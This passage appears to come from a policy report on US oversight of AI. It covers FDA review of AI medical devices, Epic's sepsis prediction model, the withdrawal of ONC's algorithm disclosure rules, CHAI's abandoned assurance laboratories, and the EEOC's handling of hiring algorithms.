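The FDA designed its system for devices that stay much the same after approval. A maker that changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety normally has to submit it again. Under this rule, a maker of AI software could need a new application every time it retrains the model, which would give it a reason to leave a flawed version in use.

In 2019 the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans, which the agency would approve along with the device. Congress authorized these plans in 2022. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) lists three parts of a plan: a description of the future changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can release any update that stays within it without another FDA review.

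UpDoc's plan allows the company to add insulin products, raise the maximum dose that a doctor can set, accept readings from other glucose monitors and support languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. Every update must pass all the automated tests. Readings from another source must exactly match the values a patient would have entered by hand. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning that the same information always produces the same dose. The company needs a new clearance for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety, and selling the changed product without one would be illegal.

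The FDA has a more developed way of handling software that changes than the FAA or NHTSA. But under a change control plan, the FDA approves a test before anyone knows the result, and the company runs the test. That works well when the pass mark is clear, such as an exact match between two numbers. It is less reassuring when the change is a new language, which UpDoc's plan classifies as a user interface improvement. An app that talks to patients might interpret insulin instructions less accurately in Mandarin than in English, and the public summary of the plan gives no separate pass mark for accuracy in a new language.

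### How many devices had clinical testing

Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public documents for all 903 AI devices on its list in August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 percent) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24 percent). For the remaining 180, they did not indicate whether there had been one.

Most of the studies with a stated design were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on stored records, such as old scans with a known diagnosis. Windecker and colleagues counted 193 retrospective studies, 41 prospective studies without randomization, and 12 randomized trials. The documents did not give a design for the other 259. Prospective studies collect new data as patients receive care, and randomized trials can also compare patients whose doctors had the software with similar patients whose doctors did not.

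Retrospective tests are cheap and can show whether software finds what experts found, but many are small. Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices cleared by July 2023, and among those that reported a sample size, the median was 300. Suppose that 100 of 300 stored scans show a tumor and the software finds 90 of them. The true detection rate could plausibly be from about 83 to 94 percent. If only ten of the tumors were in women under 40, the test would provide very little evidence of how well the software works for them. Lin and colleagues found that the documents for more than 95 percent of the devices did not report the demographic makeup of the people tested.

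Even an accurate program may not help patients. It could find more small tumors that would never have caused harm, or flag so many healthy scans that radiologists start to ignore it. Researchers have to measure patient outcomes to find out, and makers rarely report these to the FDA. Lin and colleagues found three devices whose documents included them.

A larger study found the same number by another method. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trial registrations linked from the FDA's pages on 1,357 devices and searched for related publications. They found 34 devices with registered trials, 30 of them prospective. Three devices had trials with a primary outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life.

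The title of that study overstates its evidence. The search could easily have missed a trial that the FDA's page did not link to, and hospitals sometimes test a product after clearance without the maker's involvement. The FDA may also have seen data that it did not publish. But the gap is so large that a few dozen missed trials would not close it, and doctors usually cannot find out from the FDA's documents whether a particular product helps patients.

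### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalling a medical device can mean removing it from use or correcting it, for example with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices, some many times, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through 510(k).

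Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. They adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020, but not for whether the product included hardware, which matters a great deal.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Makers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But makers had also recalled 12.1 percent of the products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only products. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other differences, the effect of clinical evidence became uncertain. For a typical radiology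 product, they estimated the chance of a recall in the first year at 4.9 percent without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the plausible ranges overlapped widely.

Some of the recalls had nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list a faulty locking mechanism that stopped a scanner from working and grease that caused marks on images of the head. Others concerned software errors that could harm patients, including wrong doses and flipped images. Recalls are also a poor way to detect the failure that worries critics of AI most. If a program misses slightly more tumors in one group of patients, each missed tumor may look like an ordinary diagnostic error, and perhaps nobody will ever report the software.

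### Software the FDA leaves alone

The FDA also influences the market by deciding what it will not review. In 2016, Congress narrowed the agency's authority by excluding several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative programs and electronic patient records. Much hospital software is therefore outside device review. The law also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. One condition for this exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

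In 2022 the FDA interpreted these exclusions fairly narrowly. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, warned that developers might avoid adding useful, low-risk AI to electronic health records because a tool that combined several kinds of data could count as a device. Developers also had a reason to make software offer several options, since a program that gave only one recommendation was more likely to need clearance.

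The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. According to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), the agency will generally not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program that suggests one antibiotic could avoid FDA review if it shows the doctor the test results and the reasoning behind the choice. Orrick still expects the FDA to regulate opaque models, software for urgent decisions and software that tells a doctor what to do.

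The change allows some generative AI into clinics without FDA review. Its safety depends on doctors checking the recommendations, but the condition requires only that they be able to review the reasoning. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, and a doctor with 30 patients to see may not have time to test it.

The FDA made a similar change for wearable devices. A wristband that estimates blood pressure or blood oxygen can now remain a "general wellness" product if it is noninvasive and low-risk and its maker makes no medical claims. It may tell wearers to consider seeing a professional but may not offer a diagnosis. The previous year, the FDA had objected to an uncleared blood pressure feature from the wearable maker WHOOP. Under the new guidance, a company could offer much the same measurement without clearance if it avoided medical claims.

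These boundaries depend on the software's purpose and how much a doctor can check, unlike the banking agencies' exclusion of generative AI three months later. But the FDA set them through guidance and a promise not to enforce, and a later administration could withdraw both as quickly as this one issued them.

### Has the FDA cleared a generative AI device?

The Congressional Research Service wrote in a brief of June 10, 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that used generative AI. Fifteen days later, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), UpDoc announced what it called the first clearance of a device that uses large language models to talk to patients.

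The announcement may refer to the December 2025 clearance, in which case the brief was already out of date. But neither the FDA's letter nor its decision summary mentions a language model. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, could not determine whether UpDoc meant that clearance or a newer one not yet in the FDA's database, although it titled its article *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Mesko still counted no generative devices in September.

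If UpDoc did mean the December clearance, the FDA cleared a language model for use with patients by comparing it with an insulin calculator. Innolitics thinks the agency accepted this because the model only holds the conversation, while fixed rules calculate the dose. That design prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the model can still misunderstand the patient. If someone says "one eighteen" and the app records a blood sugar of 180, the rules will calculate a dose for the wrong blood sugar. The FDA's public documents do not give an error rate for these conversations. Innolitics traces the product to a randomized trial of a voice-based system at Stanford, but the FDA's documents do not cite that trial as evidence.

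The FDA has helped several products without permitting their sale. In March 2026 it gave a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The designation brings closer contact with reviewers and priority in the queue. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports the same status for a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, September 2026) describes the FDA's selection of an AI therapy agent from Limbic for a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can ask the FDA to waive some premarket requirements while they collect data from real patients. The FDA does not appear to have announced another clearance for a generative device by early December.

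### Testing software like a trainee doctor

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by October 19. The paper contains more concrete ideas about testing language models than the federal banking agencies had published by then, though it is neither a rule nor draft guidance.

The paper begins by proposing to rank risk on two scales, one for how serious a wrong output would be and one for how strongly the software directs the user or acts on its own. A program that drafts a note for a doctor to edit would rank low on the second scale, while one that changes a patient's medication by itself would rank high. The law firm Covington (2026) calls this a useful starting point that leaves many important questions open.

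The FDA suggests testing devices before sale with a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. The device would first answer a set of benchmark cases. Its maker would then confirm in a clinical setting that it performs as intended. This avoids the need to test every possible conversation, a need that also makes bank chatbots hard to validate.

When an FDA advisory committee discussed the idea in November 2024, members pointed out a weakness in the comparison with doctors. AI systems do not reason as people do. An examiner can assume that a young doctor who answers hard questions about heart failure also knows the basics, which people usually learn first. A language model may answer the hard questions and then fail when a patient describes the symptoms in slang. The clinical stage might reveal such failures, but only if it includes enough ordinary patients.

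The FDA also suggests checking devices after sale. Makers could repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* highlights a passage about accepting less study before sale in exchange for more of this monitoring. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring.

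Many device makers will build on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update the model at any time. A change control plan covers changes that the device maker has planned, so it may be of little use when a supplier replaces the model. The law firm Katten notes that makers may have to monitor the supplier's model as well as their own. Committee members warned in 2024 that some suppliers do not disclose their training data, so makers may not learn much about the models they use.

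*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Groups representing doctors and hospitals argued that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The agency has made AI one of its guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Judging by its record, final guidance could still take a while. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, and more than a year later Michelle Tarver, the head of its device center, said that officials were still considering the comments.

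### Fewer staff, same deadlines

The device center had 2,260 employees in 2024. It left its staff total out of its 2025 report, and the health department would not give the number to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. ProPublica reported in August 2025 that the center had lost about 22 percent of its workforce through cuts and departures. The FDA as a whole lost about 21 percent of its staff, more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026.

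The cuts in 2025 affected experts in AI and digital health, although the agency reinstated some, MedTech Dive reported. Others left because they no longer felt their jobs were secure. An FDA reviewer said in MedTech Dive's *'Cracks show' as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads* that several divisions had lost all their team leaders to industry jobs. The health department said the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but on March 25, 2026, the federal jobs site listed only 13 openings at the agency. A former official estimated that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training.

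The FDA nevertheless kept up its output. The device center received 21,780 submissions in 2025, about a thousand more than in 2024, and authorized 124 novel devices, compared with 120. It said it was on track to meet its main targets for review times. It also issued more warning letters and recall notices than in 2024. The clearest decline was in policy work, where the center issued 21 guidance documents, down from 38.

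User fees help explain why the center protected its review times. Device companies pay the FDA when they submit products, and every five years the agency and the industry negotiate how much it can collect and which goals it must meet in return. The current agreement includes review deadlines and hiring targets, and negotiations over the next one were under way in early 2026. The fees pay for reviewers whom Congress might not otherwise fund, but they also give the industry a say in the agency's goals, and companies notice delays sooner than anyone notices careless reviews.

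Meeting a deadline is weak evidence that a review was good. Lawyers and consultants told MedTech Dive that the FDA's letters had become less detailed and that new reviewers sometimes reversed their predecessors' positions. In one case, reviewers discussed a company's analysis of AI performance with the company before it applied, then changed their expectations a year later. These lawyers and consultants are paid to get products through review, so they are not neutral, but they complained more about inconsistency than strictness. Agencies find it harder to treat similar products alike when they lose staff who remember earlier decisions.

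### Too slow or too lenient

Some developers say that review is unclear, slow and hard to navigate. According to Sandalow and colleagues, some have abandoned promising tools because of the cost, and others avoid making medical claims so that their products don't need clearance. Patients may not realize that the FDA has not reviewed these products. Delays in clearance can also harm patients, for example by keeping stroke-detection software out of use. By the end of 2025, the FDA had considered exempting several types of AI radiology software from 510(k) review.

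Given the number of authorizations, FDA review probably does not block most AI tools. The agency authorized almost three times as many in 2025 as in 2020, and it cleared UpDoc in less than three months. But those figures leave out the months companies spend preparing applications and the products they abandoned, which nobody has counted well.

The stronger evidence for critics of 510(k) is that few makers have shown that their AI devices improve patients' health, and about a quarter of the devices in Windecker's sample had no clinical performance study. These figures show that the FDA often clears software without learning whether it helps patients. They do not show that the devices are dangerous, and the recall studies only weakly support that conclusion. Comparing a program's results with experts' measurements may be enough if the program measures the volume of a heart chamber, but it is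 not enough if the program decides which patients a radiologist should see first, because it may help some patients by making others wait.

Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective studies or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances are more attractive for moderate-risk software because patients could use a promising tool while the maker finds out whether it works. The FDA's ideas for monitoring generative devices are somewhat similar.

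But both would require the FDA to follow products closely after sale, and it has fewer people and perhaps too little legal power to do that. GAO recommended in 2024 that the agency tell Congress what changes to its authority it would need to oversee AI devices. In the FDA's 2026 funding law, Congress ordered a report within 90 days on any new powers the agency needed to monitor how AI devices perform once patients are using them.

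## Hospital AI and the plan for private testing laboratories

Much of the AI in American hospitals never goes through FDA review. It is built into the electronic record systems that doctors and nurses already use, and it predicts, for example, which patients will deteriorate or return within a month. Congress excluded some of this software from device review, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for some of the rest. The federal office that certifies record systems tried to fill part of the gap by requiring developers to disclose facts about their prediction tools. Those requirements end on December 28, 2026. A coalition of hospitals and technology companies planned a network of private laboratories to test the tools, but dropped the plan in 2025.

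### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although no regulator had reviewed it as a medical device.

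The best-known independent test appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes, using ten months of records from 2018 and 2019 that covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. According to a summary by NHLBI, the federal heart and lung institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 percent, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients, which implies that only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis.

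Epic had claimed much better accuracy. The usual measure is the "area under the curve", the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Part of the difference came from how the two sides defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria from federal health agencies. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said billing codes alone were too imprecise to mean much to hospitals or patients.

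The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) later reported that the model did no better than chance when it could use only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so some of its high scores probably reflected a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis, and an early warning is of little use by then.

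Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and it is trained on each hospital's own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, this time consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The model did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

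False alarms remained common. With the alarm set to catch 60 percent of cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of cases, depending on the hospital. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model.

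The best setting for the alarm varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60 percent of cases, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, but many hospitals lack the data scientists to do this.

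The FDA can review sepsis tools and has authorized one, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an area under the curve of 0.81 for patients at hospitals that did not supply the development data. That is no better than Epic's second version, although the patients differed too much for a fair comparison. The advantage of review was that the maker had to show the FDA its evidence before selling the product.

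### Disclosure without a performance standard

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a program that certifies record software for abilities such as exchanging data with other systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in certain Medicare programs. As a result, certified software supports care at more than 96 percent of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. ONC could therefore influence nearly every hospital's record system, even though it had no authority to approve medical products.

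ONC used this influence in a rule published in January 2024. From January 2025, any certified software that offered a prediction tool had to give its users 31 facts about that tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, its purpose, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain it. People in the field called the result a "model card" or compared it to a nutrition label. Developers also needed procedures for managing the tools' risks.

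The rule applied to nearly any tool that had learned from data, and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the rule did not take the level of risk into account. The rule also set no minimum accuracy, so a developer could offer an alarm that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases as long as it disclosed the tool's performance and met the risk management requirements.

This was a sensible use of limited expertise. ONC knew record software well, and it could require disclosure of the facts while leaving hospitals to decide how many false alarms were too many. A label on Epic's first model might have helped them. A careful buyer who learned how Epic had defined sepsis and which inputs the model used could have asked the questions that the Michigan researchers later answered, but many hospitals had nobody who could do this.

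### ONC removes the labels

In December 2025, ONC proposed to cut 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. A further change, described in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC significantly scaled back its plans in the final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removing 14 criteria instead of 34. But ONC kept the part about AI almost as proposed. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers no longer have to display the facts about their tools, keep them up to date, or follow the risk management requirements.

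Nonalgorithmic sets out ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal had opposed it. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than doctors treating patients.

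The commenters were right about that. A doctor with a sick patient has no time to read about training data, so the fact that few did proves little. ONC's argument about the FDA is weaker still, because the FDA had relaxed its own policy on decision-support software nine months earlier. The discrimination rule doesn't fill the gap either, because it may apply to a sepsis alarm that works worse for Black patients but not to one that works equally badly for everyone.

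### The plan for assurance laboratories

While ONC was writing its disclosure rule, a private group called the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), formed in 2021, proposed testing the tools directly. Brian Anderson, a doctor then at the research organization MITRE, helped found CHAI and became its chief executive. In a late 2023 article in the medical journal JAMA, its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes how the labs were later scrapped.

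Under the plan, independent assessors would check a developer's tool against agreed standards before a hospital bought it. Anderson talked of about 30 laboratories, spread across the country so that their patient records would reflect its regions and populations. Hospitals that could not run their own tests would benefit from the results.

CHAI's members included Microsoft, Google, Amazon, the Mayo Clinic, and the health systems of Duke and Stanford. By late 2025 it had more than 3,000 members, including startups and small clinics. Founding health systems had pledged $1.25 million. Some startups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, on terms that neither side disclosed.

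Federal officials were involved from early on. Micky Tripathi, the head of ONC, and Troy Tazbaz, who ran the FDA's digital health center, co-wrote the JAMA proposal. Both joined CHAI's board as nonvoting members when it became a nonprofit in March 2024. They left that July, after Republicans in Congress objected. Anderson said CHAI would keep working closely with the government to define the laboratories (Becker's Hospital Review, *Federal officials withdrawal from health AI coalition*).

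### Judging competitors

The main objection was that CHAI's leading members would be judging their rivals. Google and Microsoft sell health AI, and large academic hospitals develop their own. A startup might have had to show its product to a laboratory inside one of these hospitals, whose verdict would affect its sales. Critics including the investment firm a16z, which backs health startups, argued that this would let the big companies control who entered the market. Developers also worried about their trade secrets.

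Gizmodo reports that in May 2024 Republican Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". The next month, Republican lawmakers warned the FDA in a letter not to outsource its role to groups that excluded small businesses from their governance. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that four Republicans later asked ONC to "walk back support" for the laboratories.

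Supporters replied that no public body could do the work. Biden administration officials said the FDA lacked the staff and resources. In a strategic plan published days before President Trump took office, HHS argued that AI tools would be too numerous and varied for the government to evaluate alone, and that evaluations had to account for local conditions, so it expected to need a "public/private approach". Hospitals also had the patient records that such tests require, which the FDA mostly lacked.

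The sepsis studies back the supporters' point about local conditions, but they also show the limits of the plan. If four large health systems needed very different alarm settings for the same model, a hospital in rural Iowa could not choose its setting based on a good result from a laboratory in Boston. Thirty laboratories could have screened out bad products, but each hospital would still have had to do some of its own testing.

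The claim that government cannot check AI vendors also has exceptions. In a six-state pilot program, companies use AI to help Medicare decide whether to pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after people reviewed the rest. Medicare could check this because it was the customer and had the records. An agency that neither buys the software nor holds the data would find this much harder.

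### Why the network never opened

CHAI began promising results before it had settled basic questions about the laboratories. At a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from member organizations were still discussing who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay, how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, and how poorer hospitals would get the findings. Anderson was meanwhile telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. In September, a senior HHS official had announced that the government would launch a national network, and Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he did not know what that meant.

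The plan collapsed early in 2025. Anderson attributes this to conversations with hospitals, including one of the country's richest, which was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Hospitals were less interested in testing before purchase than in help monitoring the tools they already used. CHAI did not announce the change until June, and even then Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead." He has since called the idea a misstep.

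The nearest thing to a laboratory was a project that CHAI announced with BeeKeeper AI in May 2025. The Mount Sinai and Morehouse medical schools supplied patient records with identifying details removed, and developers could run their heart failure models on those records inside a secure system. CHAI's other new partners sold software that helps hospitals manage their own AI, which is a different service from independent testing. In early 2026, CHAI told these partners to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI.

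The Trump administration turned against CHAI in October 2025, months after CHAI had given up on the laboratories. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused the Biden administration of "regulatory outsourcing". They said HHS would not let CHAI or any other private group act as a regulator with the government's implied backing, or make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. O'Neill told Politico that CHAI might become a "cartel" that pressured startups to join (Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*). Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI soon afterwards.

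O'Neill and Makary overstated CHAI's power when they wrote that HHS had allowed it to regulate startups. CHAI never had legal authority over anyone, and in its plan, the Biden administration said only that HHS might consider rules to encourage private testing. Their concern about conflicts of interest was reasonable, but they undercut it somewhat by asking readers to imagine the government putting Boeing in charge of airline safety, because the FAA already lets Boeing's employees do most of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. O'Neill and Makary did not say who would test hospital AI instead.

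### Accreditation and purchase contracts

Hospital accreditors have taken up part of the work. The Joint Commission, the private body that accredits many American hospitals, issued guidance on AI with CHAI and then created a voluntary certification. Its leaders said the certification should suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). In August 2026 a New Jersey health system became the first to earn it (Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Another accreditor, URAC, gave its first AI accreditations to three companies that month (Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

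These programs certify organizations rather than individual tools. A hospital with good procedures is more likely to notice a bad sepsis alarm, but its certificate does not show how accurate the alarm is. The American Heart Association is working on a laboratory that would test predictive AI for heart disease and related conditions, which is closer to CHAI's original idea. CHAI has moved on to other projects. In July 2026 it began helping public health agencies evaluate generative AI, as PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) reports. In August it set up a group on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

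Once the disclosure requirements end, hospitals that want the 31 facts will have to negotiate for them. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the list into their purchase contracts, ask for it again with every update, and record how often staff override each tool. A large hospital system can probably do all of this, but a small one may have little bargaining power with a company like Epic. If overseeing a few models costs a rich hospital millions of dollars a year, a small one is also unlikely to have the staff to check what the company tells it.

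## The US employment discrimination agency and hiring algorithms

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. In 2022 and 2023 it explained how those laws applied to software that screens job applicants. It took the explanations off its website in 2025, although Congress had not changed the laws in the meantime.

### Guidelines, investigations and lawsuits

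The main law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Under Title VII, the EEOC can write procedural rules, for example on how to file a complaint, but it cannot write binding rules about what counts as discrimination. It can only publish its reading of the law, which judges may follow or ignore. But it can issue binding regulations under the laws on age and disability discrimination.

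Most cases begin when a worker files a complaint, known as a charge. The EEOC investigates and, if it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law, tries to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, the agency can sue a private employer, but it cannot impose a fine. Workers whose cases it does not take up can get a "right to sue" letter and sue on their own. The agency receives tens of thousands of charges a year and takes very few to court. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

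This system works badly for hiring software because applicants rarely know that a program rejected them, let alone how it treated everyone else. An EEOC commissioner can file a charge without a complaint, but the agency still needs some reason to suspect a particular employer. It has no power to review a hiring tool before employers use it.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

An employer can break Title VII without meaning to. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a neutral practice disadvantages a group without sufficient justification.

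Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective, less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Disparate impact doctrine suits hiring algorithms well because it does not require anyone to have intended the harm. A model trained on the résumés of a firm's successful employees might learn to favor people without career gaps, and so reject more women than men, because women more often take time off to raise children.

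In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for spotting a disparity. Officials divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and generally treat a result below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. If a program advances 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, the rates are 60 and 40 percent. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

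The rule is unreliable for very small and very large groups. If the program passes five of ten men and three of ten women, it fails the rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If it passes 60 percent of 50,000 male applicants and 55 percent of 50,000 female applicants, it meets the threshold. Yet chance would almost never produce that gap, and another 2,500 women would have passed at the men's rate. The guidelines therefore allow officials to consider statistical significance too.

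An employer whose test has an adverse impact can defend it by "validating" it, which means producing evidence that the test relates to the job. The employer can show that scores predict performance, that the test contains a fair sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the job requires. A model that scores résumés is harder to defend than a typing test for typists, because the employer can compare scores with performance only for the people it hired. If the model was trained on biased supervisors' ratings, it may also predict those ratings accurately and reproduce the bias.

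### How the EEOC applied old law to software

The EEOC began an initiative on AI in 2021 and published its first document on the subject in May 2022. The document covered the Americans with Disabilities Act, which protects individuals as well as groups. The agency said employers might have to offer a different test to an applicant whose disability made the software's assessment unfair. It gave the example of a chatbot that rejects anyone with a long gap in employment. If an applicant had stopped working to get medical treatment, the chatbot might be screening that person out because of a disability.

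The second document, issued in May 2023, extended the 1978 Title VII guidelines to software. The EEOC reasoned that a program used to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss could be a "selection procedure", like a written test. Employers could therefore use the four-fifths rule as a first check, but the agency warned that passing it did not prove a tool was lawful. An employer could also be responsible for a tool bought from another company.

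This was a modest extension of familiar law. The EEOC didn't need to understand how a neural network works, because an investigator could count who applied and who passed. But the 2023 document covered only how to measure a disparity, and left the harder problem of validating a machine-learning model to guidelines from 1978. It also left the testing to employers, who often depended on their software suppliers for the data.

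The EEOC issued both documents as technical assistance, which the chair could approve without a commission vote. It could have proposed a binding regulation instead, at least for disability discrimination.

### The iTutorGroup settlement

The EEOC's best-known case about hiring software had little to do with AI. In May 2022 it sued iTutorGroup, a group of companies that hired American tutors to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this after submitting two applications that differed only in date of birth and getting an interview only for the one with the later date.

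The companies settled in 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing. The EEOC said they had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants, so the settlement averaged less than $1,825 per applicant.

The case showed that the EEOC could apply a 1967 age discrimination law to an automated decision. It did not test the agency's approach to machine learning, because the alleged rule was a simple age limit that a person had deliberately written. The EEOC therefore did not need the four-fifths rule, a validation study or the theory of disparate impact. Because the companies settled, no judge decided whether they had broken the law. The agency could bring the same case today, since its later policy change concerns unintentional discrimination.

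### The reversal of 2025

Soon after taking office, President Trump removed two Democratic commissioners, leaving the EEOC without enough members to hold votes for much of 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*. In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. Andrea Lucas, then the EEOC's acting chair, promised to comply "fully and robustly".

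Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by another employers' law firm, reports that, as a result, the EEOC took down both AI documents and a fact sheet on wearable technology. The agency also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists, who could work out whether a company's software disadvantaged a group. On September 15 it told its field offices to close every investigation based only on disparate impact by the end of the month and send the workers right-to-sue letters.

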